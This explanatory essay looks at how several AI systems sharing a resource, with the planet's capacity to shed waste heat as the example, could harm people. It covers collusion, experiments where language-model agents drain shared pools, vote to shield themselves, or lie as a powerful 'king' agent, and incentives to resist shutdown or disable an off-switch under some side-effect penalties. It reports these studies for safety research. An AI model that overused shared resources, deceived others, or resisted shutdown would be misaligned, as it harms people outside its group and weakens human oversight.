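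In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton argues that algorithms are more likely to commit crimes as a side effect than as an aim. His formula uses the system's predictions, not its desires, which could make oblique intention easier to establish. But if a system never predicted the effects of its waste heat, the formula would not apply, and any blame would fall on people who should have predicted them.

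### The responsibility of the makers

A developer's state of mind can differ from its system's. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted at least in part, recognizes four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A system might be practically certain that its plan would kill everyone, which corresponds to knowledge. A company that released the system believing there was a 5 percent chance of this would have consciously taken an enormous risk, which is closer to recklessness. A company that never considered the danger might be negligent.

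Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to measure blame that does not require any intention. They compare what an agent did with each alternative:

degree of blame = increase in the probability of harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The agent's degree of blame is calculated relative to each alternative, and the highest result is used. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. Suppose a year of further testing would have reduced the risk from 5 percent to 1 percent at an extra cost of 10, and that N is 100. Relative to that alternative, the company's degree of blame is 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. This figure is low because it leaves out how bad the outcome would be, so it does not mean that the company did little wrong.

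The company can be judged by probabilities other than the ones it believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. They would judge him by the probability he would have assigned if he had read them. By the same standard, a developer could not escape blame by ignoring published evidence about its systems.

Competition makes individual blame harder to assign. Suppose that if one company held back, there would be a 90 percent chance that another would release an equally dangerous system. Holding back would then reduce the risk only from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, so by this measure the first company would bear very little blame. The same would be true of every other company. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem among fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. They propose assessing the group as if it were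 a single agent, which could have avoided the whole 5 percent risk by agreeing to stop, but they leave open how to divide the blame among its members.

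## What changes when there are several AI systems

When several AI systems share the Earth, no single system controls how hot it gets. Each system's waste heat warms the planet for all the others and for people. This warming is an *externality*, a harm that one party causes and others bear. The Earth's capacity to radiate heat into space is a *commons*, a limited resource that is hard to keep anyone from using.

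Economists have studied commons mainly through fisheries and pastures. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main ideas. H. Scott Gordon showed in 1954 that when anyone may fish, competition eliminates the surplus the fishery could have yielded. Garrett Hardin popularized the phrase "tragedy of the commons" for such overuse in 1968. Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can avoid it by monitoring one another and punishing overuse, mildly at first and then more severely. In Ostrom's cases, the people who made the rules generally depended on the resource themselves, whereas people living alongside powerful AI systems might depend on a cool planet but have no say in the rules.

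### A model of shared heat

An illustrative model shows how much this matters. Each of n systems chooses an amount of heat h, and their total is H. More heat means more useful work, but each unit of work is worth less as the planet warms, and at a total of 100 the machines fail. Each system gains

h × (100 − H)

Ecosystems would collapse at 20 W/m², about 12% of the 172 W/m² at which the oceans would begin to escape. People can therefore bear a total of about 20 W/m².

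When total heat is H, a system that adds a unit gains 100 − H points from that unit but loses 1 point on each of the h units it already produces. If each system decides independently, it keeps adding heat until the gain equals the loss. Four identical systems then produce 20 units each, for a total of 80, and each gains 20 × 20 = 400 points. If they cooperate, they choose a total of 50 units, which maximizes their combined gain, H × (100 − H). Each then produces 12.5 units and gains 625 points.

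| Systems | Total heat | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| One system, or any number cooperating | 50 | 2,500 |
| Two acting alone | 67 | 2,222 |
| Four acting alone | 80 | 1,600 |
| Nine acting alone | 90 | 900 |
| Any number held to what people can bear | 12 | 1,056 |

Cooperation benefits the machines greatly but doesn't save people. Cooperating systems stop at 50 because more heat would harm the machines, but 50 is still more than four times what people can tolerate.

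A charge on heat could bring the total down to 12. With a charge of c points per unit, the best total for cooperating systems is (100 − c)/2, so the charge has to be 76. If four systems act alone, their total is 4/5 of (100 − c), and the charge has to be 85. The difference of 9 is the harm that the systems do to one another, because at a total of 12 each produces 3 units, and an extra unit from one system takes 3 points from each of the other three. Cooperating systems already take this harm into account, but it still takes a charge of 76 to make them protect people.

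The charge has to apply to every system. If one of the four avoided it, that system would produce 50 units by itself. The other three would still be charged 85 points per unit and would do best to shut down their machines, but the total would be four times what it should be.

The model leaves out growth, fighting and the possibility of moving into space, and it treats all the systems as equals.

### Who an agreement protects

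In the model, an agreement among the systems protects only the systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some of them and worse for none. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by fixing prices.

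By this definition, a group of AI systems could avoid conflict entirely and still ruin the planet. A total of 80 counts as a conflict because all four systems would gain by cutting back, but a total of 50 does not, even if it kills everyone, because the systems would lose something by reducing it further.

Hammond and colleagues also warn that aligning each agent with its own user is not enough if the users' interests diverge. Four systems that faithfully served four companies would still produce 80 units of heat if each company cared only about its own output. This danger differs from that of the indifferent system in the opening case because every system here does what its owner wants.

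An agreement might also protect people if its members cared about them. Suppose each of the four systems counts the loss of humanity as a loss of W points. By holding the total to 12 units, cooperating systems give up 2,500 − 1,056 = 1,444 points, or 361 each, so they will do it if W is more than 361. If a system acts alone while the others produce 3 units each, it can raise its gain from 264 to 2,070 points by producing 45.5 units, so it holds back only if W is more than 1,806. The W needed to protect people is therefore about a fifth as large when the systems cooperate. When they act alone, even a high W may not protect people, because a system that expects the others to produce more than 12 units between them can't save anyone by holding back.

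One caring member may not be enough, though. At a total of 12, all four systems together gain 1,056 points, but the three indifferent ones could expect 1,875 between them from an agreement that ignored people. The caring member couldn't make up the difference, even if it gave them everything it earned. It would need other leverage, such as control over a resource the others needed.

### Coalitions and newcomers

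Some people hope to create a balance among several superintelligences so that none of them can dominate. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would not help humanity much, because once the systems had agreed to divide the available resources among themselves, they would not want to divide them again with newcomers.

The model supports this, with a qualification. Four cooperating systems gain 625 points each, and admitting a fifth on equal terms would reduce that to 500. But if the fifth had its own machines and the four couldn't stop it, leaving it out would be worse for them, because the coalition and the outsider would then behave like two competing systems and each coalition member would gain only 278. The coalition would therefore admit a newcomer strong enough to compete with it, although it would prefer that the newcomer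 had never existed. People's best threat is to build another superintelligence, but that also gives the coalition a reason to disarm them.

Supporters of a balance of power could answer that rivals would keep one another in check, and systems competing for the same resources would have reason to. If three of the four systems in the model disabled the fourth, each would gain 625 points instead of 400, the same as if all four cooperated. However, total heat would fall only from 80 to 75, and a single victor would still produce 50. This kind of rivalry affects who produces the heat much more than the total amount. It could be more useful early on, when a system might expose a rival's plans to people who could still act on the warning.

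A more promising hope is that AI systems would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same laws would protect people. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need a country whose inhabitants obey the law and respect property, even if those inhabitants don't share their values.

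This argument is strongest if an exception for people would weaken the law for everyone. A system that expects newer models to overtake it has some reason to want rules that protect the obsolete, and people might benefit from them too. But AI systems could presumably tell people and machines apart and write laws that covered only machines. Europeans had property laws when they took land from Native Americans. Yudkowsky cites Native Americans as a people with whom peaceful trade was not the most profitable option.

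Property law would also protect people only partly, because it wouldn't keep out heat. People would need a separate law limiting heat, and machines that wrote one for their own benefit would set the limit at 50.

### What people could offer in trade

People might instead offer the systems something in return for holding back. In the model, the offer to four cooperating systems would have to be worth at least 1,444 points, or 58 percent of the most that the systems could earn. People could offer less to systems that had failed to cooperate, since those systems earn only 1,600 points and would lose only 544 by cutting back to 12. But those systems would also be harder to hold to a bargain.

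The usual argument that people would always have something to sell relies on the economist David Ricardo's principle of *comparative advantage*, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

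Yudkowsky accepts the principle but points out that it assumes both countries' workers exist and doesn't guarantee that they can earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the cost of feeding them.

Suppose the land and sunlight that feed one person are worth 10 points a year to an AI system as a site for solar panels, and the person's work is worth 3 points a year to it. If the system pays 2 points for the work, both sides gain from the trade. But the person can't pay 10 points in rent, so the system does better by taking the land and losing the worker. To outbid the system, people would have to turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what it values than it could, which Yudkowsky thinks would be odd.

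The result changes if the person owns the land and the system respects their ownership. The person can then rent out part of it, live on the rest, and never work. If AI systems become much better than people at nearly everything, people's safety in a market will therefore depend much less on their labor than on their property and whether anyone can enforce their claim to it.

### Legal rights for AI systems

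The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a way of giving AI systems a stake in such a legal order. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they describe people and capable AI systems with different goals as being in a prisoner's dilemma. People have reason to shut down or retrain such a system before it can harm them, and the system has reason to disable people first. Each side does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, even though they would both be better off at peace.

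Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for certain harms. The systems could then keep what they earned, and both they and humans would lose future trade if they went to war with each other. Salib and Goldstein think these rights would do more for human safety than only a right not to be switched off, because people would gain little by respecting that right and so might break their promise to respect it.

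A simple condition shows what this proposal depends on. Let v be what a system gains from trade each year, A what it would gain at once from a successful attack, and γ the discount rate. Peace is better for the system if

v / (1 − γ) > A

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 points (A), trade is worth 5 points a year (v) and the yearly discount factor (γ) is 0.99. Trade is worth 500 points in total, so the system keeps the peace. If better machines later reduce the value of trading with people to 0.5 points a year, the total falls to 50 and the system attacks. A risk of failure would make attacking less attractive, but a system close to absolute power would face little risk. The proposal is therefore most convincing for the period in which AI systems still need people and could plausibly lose a war against them. That period may matter a lot, because mutual fear alone could start a war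 during it.

Rights would also raise a problem specific to resource acquisition, because a system that can own property can lawfully keep buying land and power stations. Its waste heat would affect even people who had no contract with it. The right to sue might help if people could also sue the system for damages from overheating, but they would have to do so before the warming had gone too far.

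### Language models sharing a resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether groups of language models can restrain themselves when restraint would benefit the group. In its best-known version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so each agent can safely take 10 tons from a full lake. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

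The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 percent of runs across the lake and two similar scenarios. Most models never did. Overuse rose by 22 percent when Piatti and colleagues prevented the agents from talking. Reminding the agents what would happen if everyone took more than a sustainable share kept the resource going for four months longer on average.

These models are now old, and the early failures partly reflected poor reasoning. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated only the lake scenario and found that GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for the full year in every run, while most smaller models destroyed it within two months. The study also mixed strong and weak models. When a single GPT-4o-mini joined four copies of DeepSeek-V3, it took too much in the first month,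 but it cut its catch after the others proposed a limit, and the lake survived. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini, the lake survived in only one of three runs, and with three copies it collapsed in the first month, before discussion could help.

Discussion works less well against an agent that doesn't want to cooperate. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced one of five agents with a model trained to be antisocial. The 15 groups with this change lasted less than four months on average, and none reached the twelfth month. All five of the original model's groups reached it. One uncharged system has a similar effect in the heat model.

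Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 share an energy reserve that partly refilled itself. The agents could not communicate, and each was instructed to keep its own operations running. The groups preserved the reserve when their needs were no greater than its maximum refill rate. When their needs were 20 percent above that rate, they emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, although they could have avoided this by using less.

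Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round at 95 percent of the one before, but the agents behaved more like users who valued each round at 90 to 92 percent. Telling the models to reason harder reduced Gemini's shortfall by more than three-quarters but did not help the other two models. More reasoning can even make matters worse. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free riders in a game where agents contributed to a shared fund.

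### Laws, kings and bystanders

In one experiment, groups of AI agents that could make binding laws did little better under scarcity than groups that could only talk. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents in a version of the fishery write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, laws raised the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 percent, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the share rose only from 0 to 2.5 percent.

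The agents often proposed laws that would remove a member to save the rest, but rarely passed them. In a controlled test, a removal law passed 8 percent of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55 percent when the law delayed the removal until a later crisis, so that the ballot named nobody. The agents also protected themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, approved its own removal laws in 85 percent of votes when they named another agent and in 3 percent when they named itself.

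This is worrying for people who have no vote, because a decision to allow 50 units of heat resembles the version of the law that agents were willing to pass, in that both name no victims and take effect later. More hopefully, Rehm also found that when groups began with savings, 27.5 percent got through the shortage, nearly all without removing anyone. Groups with something to spare may be less willing to sacrifice their members, and perhaps outsiders too.

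*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested what happens when one agent has much more power than the others. When four copies of a model had equal power, five of the six models in the main results always preserved a shared pool. When one copy was made a king, which chose after the others and could take everything that was left, the survival rate fell by 77 percent on average, and by 87 percent if the king could also lie about the size of the pool. Groups of GPT-5 always survived as equals but never with a king. Groups of GPT-4o always survived in both cases, so power didn't make every model greedy. Because a model that is restrained among equals can be destructive as a king, tests among equals are weak evidence of how a system would treat people much weaker than itself.

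In all these experiments, the agents that overuse the resource also suffer from its loss, including Borah's king, who loses future income when the pool collapses. The experiments therefore test whether AI systems can get from 80 to 50 in the heat model. They don't test whether the systems would go from 50 to 12 for the sake of someone else, and a system could become excellent at the first task without improving at the second.

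Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, mention a real case involving programs that collect training data for language models from small websites where programmers share code. Competing programs sent so many requests that some of the sites went down. Much of the burden fell on the sites' operators, though nobody had set out to harm them.

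### When the greedy spread fastest

Even if most AI systems were restrained in their use of resources, competition could gradually replace them with systems that take more. Hanson applied this idea to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), where colonists spread from star to star, each group using local resources to launch the next. The groups that put the most effort into rapid expansion reach new stars first and leave the most descendants at the frontier. After many rounds, this selection determines how the colonists there behave, regardless of what most of the original colonists wanted.

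Willis and colleagues found a similar effect in much smaller simulations. They asked three language models to write strategies for sharing games, some for users who wanted to benefit the group and some for selfish users. A simulated population of 512 users then tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude had earned its user more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone ended up with low earnings. Imitation was enough to cause this, without any increase in the users' underlying greed.

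Hanson's argument is stronger for distant stars than for the Earth. Colonists many light-years apart can't easily stop one another, while systems on one planet can see a rival's power stations and could agree to punish it for building too many. But if they don't, a system that spares farmland and limits its heat will grow more slowly than one that doesn't, so even if training produces systems that care about people, systems that care less could outcompete them.

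### Sanctions for groups of agents

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling groups of agents through outside rules instead of relying on each agent's values. A public document would list the forbidden actions. One program would check the agents' logs and messages for violations, and another would impose penalties. In one version, an agent that keeps breaking the rules is warned, then fined, then suspended, and can return to active status through good behavior.

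The idea is to penalize each violation by more than the violator gains. In the heat model, suppose four systems agree to produce 12.5 units each. One of them could raise its gain from 625 to 977 points by cheating, so a fine of more than 352 points would deter it. Pierucci and colleagues treat such a penalty as a correction for the harm that cheating does to the others. It would work whatever the agent's values were, provided the agent wanted to keep its points.

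Pierucci and colleagues define the best outcome as the one with the highest total gain for the players. If only the four machines count as players, the rules would enforce a total of 50. To protect people, the designers would have to count them as players or simply set the limit at 12. The fine would then have to exceed 1,806 points to deter violations. If the monitor caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed about 3,600 points, which is more than the 2,070 that a cheating system could earn. Fines alone would then fail because the system couldn't pay them.

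Rules against collusion would also need care, because a monitor that punished every agreement to cut output would punish agreements to cut heat. The heat model has the same form as a standard economic model of competing firms, in which firms that agree to produce less form a cartel. Pierucci and colleagues developed their approach partly to stop AI agents from forming cartels at customers' expense.

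Suspension doesn't depend on whether an agent can pay, but someone has to be able to carry it out. A data center operator can cut off a system that rents its servers. A system with its own power stations and factories would be much harder to suspend, so the rules would have to take effect before it acquired those facilities.

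## Limits on side effects, goals and resources

Fines and suspensions restrain a system from outside, but designers could also build restraint into its objective by penalizing changes to the world or by choosing a goal that takes few resources to achieve. The objective itself would then give a system working on a hard problem a reason to stop building power stations.

### Penalties for changing the world

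An *impact measure* is a penalty, added to a system's objective, for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as

task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Designers compare the world with a baseline state, such as the one that would exist if the system had done nothing. The function d measures the world's distance from this baseline, and the weight β determines how much that distance counts.

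Krakovna and colleagues use the examples of a vase and an omelette. Suppose that breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as 3 units of change, and that β is 1. A robot will take a detour that loses it 1 point to avoid breaking the vase, but it will still break the eggs to make an omelette worth 20 points. A strict ban on irreversible changes would have ruled out the omelette.

The choice of d is harder. If d measured only whether the robot could restore the baseline, breaking a hundred vases would count no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which measures how many possible states the system has put out of reach:

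d = (1/N) × sum over all N states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(actual, x), 0)

R(s, x) is 1 if the system can certainly get from state s to state x, and 0 if it never can. Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, and a robot that does nothing could still reach them all. If pushing a box along a wall puts two arrangements out of reach, d is 0.2. If pushing it into a corner puts six out of reach, d is 0.6, so the robot has a reason to keep the box out of the corner.

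For an overheated planet, the result would depend on how the designers described the planet's states. The planet would radiate the heat into space once the machines stopped, so if the descriptions included only temperatures, the system would have made almost no state permanently unreachable. To capture the permanent harm, the descriptions would also have to include the people and species that could not come back.

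*Attainable utility preservation* measures what the agent is able to achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an agent several auxiliary goals, which can be random. Qᵢ(a) is the total reward the agent could get under auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on. The agent's adjusted reward is

R(a) − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(nothing)]

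R(a) is the task reward and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose an agent that does nothing could get 10, 8 and 6 points under three auxiliary goals, and that building a power station would raise these to 15, 12 and 6. The changes add up to 9, which is 0.375 of the original total of 24. If the station is worth 1 point for the task, the agent builds it when λ is 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, because the penalty is about 0.25 points. It doesn't build it when λ is 3, because the penalty is then about 1.13 points.

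The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted to discourage an agent from hiding to avoid shutdown, which would increase its ability to achieve most goals. Penalizing gains is also the method's best feature for limiting resource acquisition, because something like a power station is useful for most goals, so building one changes many of the Qᵢ at once.

In small grid worlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. But with λ above 1, it never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the run, which reduced every Qᵢ to zero and left a negative adjusted reward of 1 − λ.

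Another limitation is that the method protects only the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. Machines that work well at 330 K would lose few options on a planet too hot for people. The penalty would still discourage the system from gaining power stations, but human deaths from the heat would add little to the penalty.

### What to compare the world with

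A natural baseline for measuring side effects is the world as it was when the system started, but an agent with this baseline may prevent changes that others cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt before the customer can eat it.

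Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. In a second simulation, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Similarly, a system that had solved a hard problem might destroy the solution, because nobody would have had it without the system.

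Turner and colleagues avoid this with a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. However, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that people often want an agent to undo something it has done. An agent that opens a door on its way to the shops should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. A system that has finished its task should dismantle its power stations but leave the solution in place. The stepwise baseline gives it no reason to dismantle them, and the older baseline encourages it to undo the solution as well.

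One proposal is to keep the older baseline and reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, since it could keep earning rewards by staying on. They also note that doing nothing is not always safe. A system that stops steering a car on a highway will probably crash it, and one that stops managing an electricity grid could cause a blackout.

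A stepwise comparison can also miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent's only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and it can disable its off-switch now or one step later. With a discount rate of 0.996, disabling it now is worth 250 points and waiting is worth 249. The penalty therefore reflects a change of 1, although the agent would lose all 250 points if it were shut down. Turner and colleagues correct this by simulating several steps ahead. For waste heat, the simulation would have to cover decades, because the oceans warm slowly.

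Lindner and colleagues note that small actions can have large effects in a chaotic environment. If a system designed to limit its side effects could predict these effects in detail, it might find that every movement it made changed the weather, and so do nothing. Its designers would need a measure of side effects that ignored ordinary changes in the weather but counted a hurricane.

### SafeLife and tests on language models

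*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, but its reward doesn't penalize disturbing the game's green cells. Agents trained only on this reward did well at their tasks but caused a lot of damage.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation on four of the game's tasks, using a single auxiliary goal that a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

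| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

This was a good result for a method that had previously worked only in tiny grid worlds, although the agent still did more than half of the usual damage on two tasks. A simpler penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the start, prevented more damage on those two. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with this simpler penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. Attainable utility preservation was also sensitive to its weight, λ. Raising λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made it stop moving.

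Çağatan and Zhao (2026) have since tested related ideas on language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted a set of older safety grid worlds into text, including the box-pushing task, and gave models no penalty for side effects. In that task, all four models scored 6 to 10 points lower on a hidden measure of safety than on the visible reward, each of which had a maximum of about 45. Training smaller models on the reward in some of the other grid worlds widened the gap, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before finding a safer one.

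An explicit penalty can reduce harmful side effects. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small model to operate a computer and deducted points for destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per run, while useful ones rose from about 4 to 13. The model completed only about a tenth of its tasks with or without the penalty, so the experiment shows little about how the penalty would affect a capable agent. In another experiment, training with a penalty but no reward for success reduced the success rate to zero, because doing nothing was the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

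That method requires a program that can recognize each bad action, but no list of bad actions would include ordering a turbine. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method closer to attainable utility preservation. In a text adventure game, smaller models scored each action a larger model might take, and the penalty depended on how far those scores differed from the scores for the safest action. A program raised the penalty's weight after each ethical violation and lowered it after safe actions. With a target of 10 percent, violations fell from 21.5 to 10.9 percent, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. Overman and Bayati write that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. Because the program raises the penalty's weight only after a violation, it could not use human extinction to prevent later failures.

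### Waste heat under a penalty

Suppose a power station and the machines it supplies release 3 gigawatts of heat. This would eventually warm the planet by about two millionths of a degree, according to the formula used earlier for waste heat. It would take about 3.4 million such stations to cause 6 K of warming and the collapse of ecosystems.

A penalty proportional to warming would be a poor way to stop a system before then. If every station is worth the same to the system and adds nearly the same warming, the penalty will prevent either all of the stations or none, depending on its weight. Lindner and colleagues make the general point that designers who gradually lower a penalty's weight may go straight from a system that does nothing to one that is unsafe. A penalty that rises with the square of the warming would work better, because each station would add more to the penalty than the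 one before.

The designers would also have to penalize the right quantity. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system running a chemical plant, with a penalty based on the mass of its waste. The system might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. A penalty on the mass of a power station's emissions would similarly leave out its heat, and could favor a fusion plant that heated the planet while emitting little mass.

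Even a well-measured penalty can fail when there are many systems. Suppose each developer sets the penalty's weight so that its system stops at 20 terawatts, about the rate at which humanity uses energy now. One such system would warm the planet by about 0.01 K, but a thousand would warm it by about 11 K, even though each stayed within its limit. Each system's penalty compares the world with what it would have been without that system, so it doesn't count the heat from the other 999, which is present in both cases.

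If each system instead compared the planet with its original temperature, it would count everyone's heat and could stop much sooner. But it would then have the incentive that Krakovna and colleagues found in the sushi restaurant, because it could reduce its penalty by shutting down other power stations, including those that people depend on. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that existing research had studied the side effects of single agents, and suggested that one agent might be able to reverse another's damage. That could help with a misplaced box, but not with deaths.

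### Counting what others lose

A penalty could also count what a system's actions cost others. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent an adjusted reward of roughly this form:

α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the expected future reward of others

The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set how much each part counts. The others can include people, machines and natural processes such as the climate.

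In one experiment, two agents each needed the same key to enter a factory and make a box. When the first agent's coefficient α₂ was 0, it finished its box and left with the key, so the second could not finish. The first agent scored −24 and the second −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it once α₂ exceeded 1/90. Their total rose from −147 to −58. Once α₂ was above 1, the first agent let the second go first, which made no difference to the total.

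This addresses the main gap in attainable utility preservation, because deaths from heat would count even if the machines lost no options. It also handles small harms better than a threshold does. If a system's heat costs each of eight billion people a dollar a year, nobody may notice, but the total is $8 billion. A thousand considerate systems would each count such losses if they could predict how their heat added to heat from other sources.

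However, the coefficients have to be about right. In another example, an agent that gave a lot of weight to its neighbor's garden built a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that they have no realistic way yet to find out what everyone values, or to compare one agent's points with another's. Their agent may also have a reason never to finish its task, since some versions penalize harm to others only at the end.

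A valuable enough task could still outweigh the harm. To avoid this, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* proposes a system that first rules out plans that would harm the people in its care too much, then pursues its own goal with the plans that remain. Someone would still have to decide how much harm is too much and apply that limit to all the systems together.

### Milder goals

One approach is to give the system a bounded goal and apply the limit to each outcome, so that the system gains nothing by becoming a maximizer. A designer could also include an energy budget in the goal, for example by asking for the best answer the system can find with 100 megawatt-hours. But a limit on each task does not limit the number of tasks, and a thousand systems could keep accepting new ones.

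Another approach is to limit how hard a system optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals for doing this, including Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with a system that tries to make money on the stock market and has no objective to avoid causing a crash. A maximizer would choose the most profitable plan available. A quantilizer starts with a collection of plans that people have some reason to trust, ranks them by how well they achieve the goal, and picks one at random from the top few percent.

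Suppose the collection contains 1,000 equally likely plans for solving a problem. One of them overheats the planet, and it also scores highest because it provides the most computing power. The chance of choosing it depends on how selective the system is:

| The system chooses from | Average share of plans that its choice beats | Chance of the catastrophic plan |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 50% | 0.1% |
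| The top half | 75% | 0.2% |
| The top 10% | 95% | 1% |
| The top 1% | 99% | 10% |
| The best plan only | 99.9% | 100% |

If the catastrophe counts as a million points of harm, the expected harm is 1,000 points for a random plan, 10,000 for a plan from the top 10 percent, and a million for the best plan. In general, choosing from the top fraction q makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original collection, so

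expected harm ≤ expected harm of a random plan / q

A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10 percent of plans can be at most ten times as harmful, on average, as the plans it started with. This limit holds for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to measure, which is a major advantage over an impact measure.

It also keeps ordinary heat low. If the trusted plans release 100 megawatts on average, the chosen plans release at most 1 gigawatt on average. A thousand systems that each chose once would then release at most about a terawatt on average, or a twentieth of present human energy use.

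Rare catastrophes are harder to contain. If systems make a thousand independent choices, each with a 1 percent chance of landing on the catastrophic plan, the chance that at least one does is 99.996 percent. The guarantee could also weaken over time. If each new collection of trusted plans were made up of plans that systems had already chosen, the average heat could in the worst case rise tenfold each round. Eight rounds would take it from 100 megawatts to 10,000 terawatts, enough to destroy ecosystems.

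The quantilizer therefore depends on a good supply of plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares its choice of a plan to picking an apple from a large heap with only one rotten apple, then asks where designers would get a trusted set of plans. They could collect plans made by human engineers, but these would help little with a task no engineer has attempted. *Embedded Agency* also distinguishes ordinary errors in a goal from those that appear only under strong optimization. A system that optimizes less strongly mainly avoids the second kind.

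A small calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that optimizing an imperfect score can reduce the true value even when the optimization is limited. It compares methods for improving a choice among five outputs whose true value averages 0.31 at the start. With one imperfect score, a method that limited how far the probabilities could shift raised the true value to 0.60. With another score, whose error lay close to the starting point, the same method reduced the true value to 0.04 while the score rose to 0.87.

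Mild optimization also does not necessarily remove the tendency to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli's results on retargetability include quantilizers among the decision-makers they cover. A quantilizer will usually avoid acquiring resources if the trusted plans mostly avoid it, but may not if those plans are a random sample of all possible plans.

### Permission, budgets and meters

External limits on an AI system do not depend on it having the right objective. One option is to make the system ask before taking anything new. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, a program that gives each of an agent's actions only the access that action needs, and POLAR, a program that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, developers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these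 labels are only advisory.

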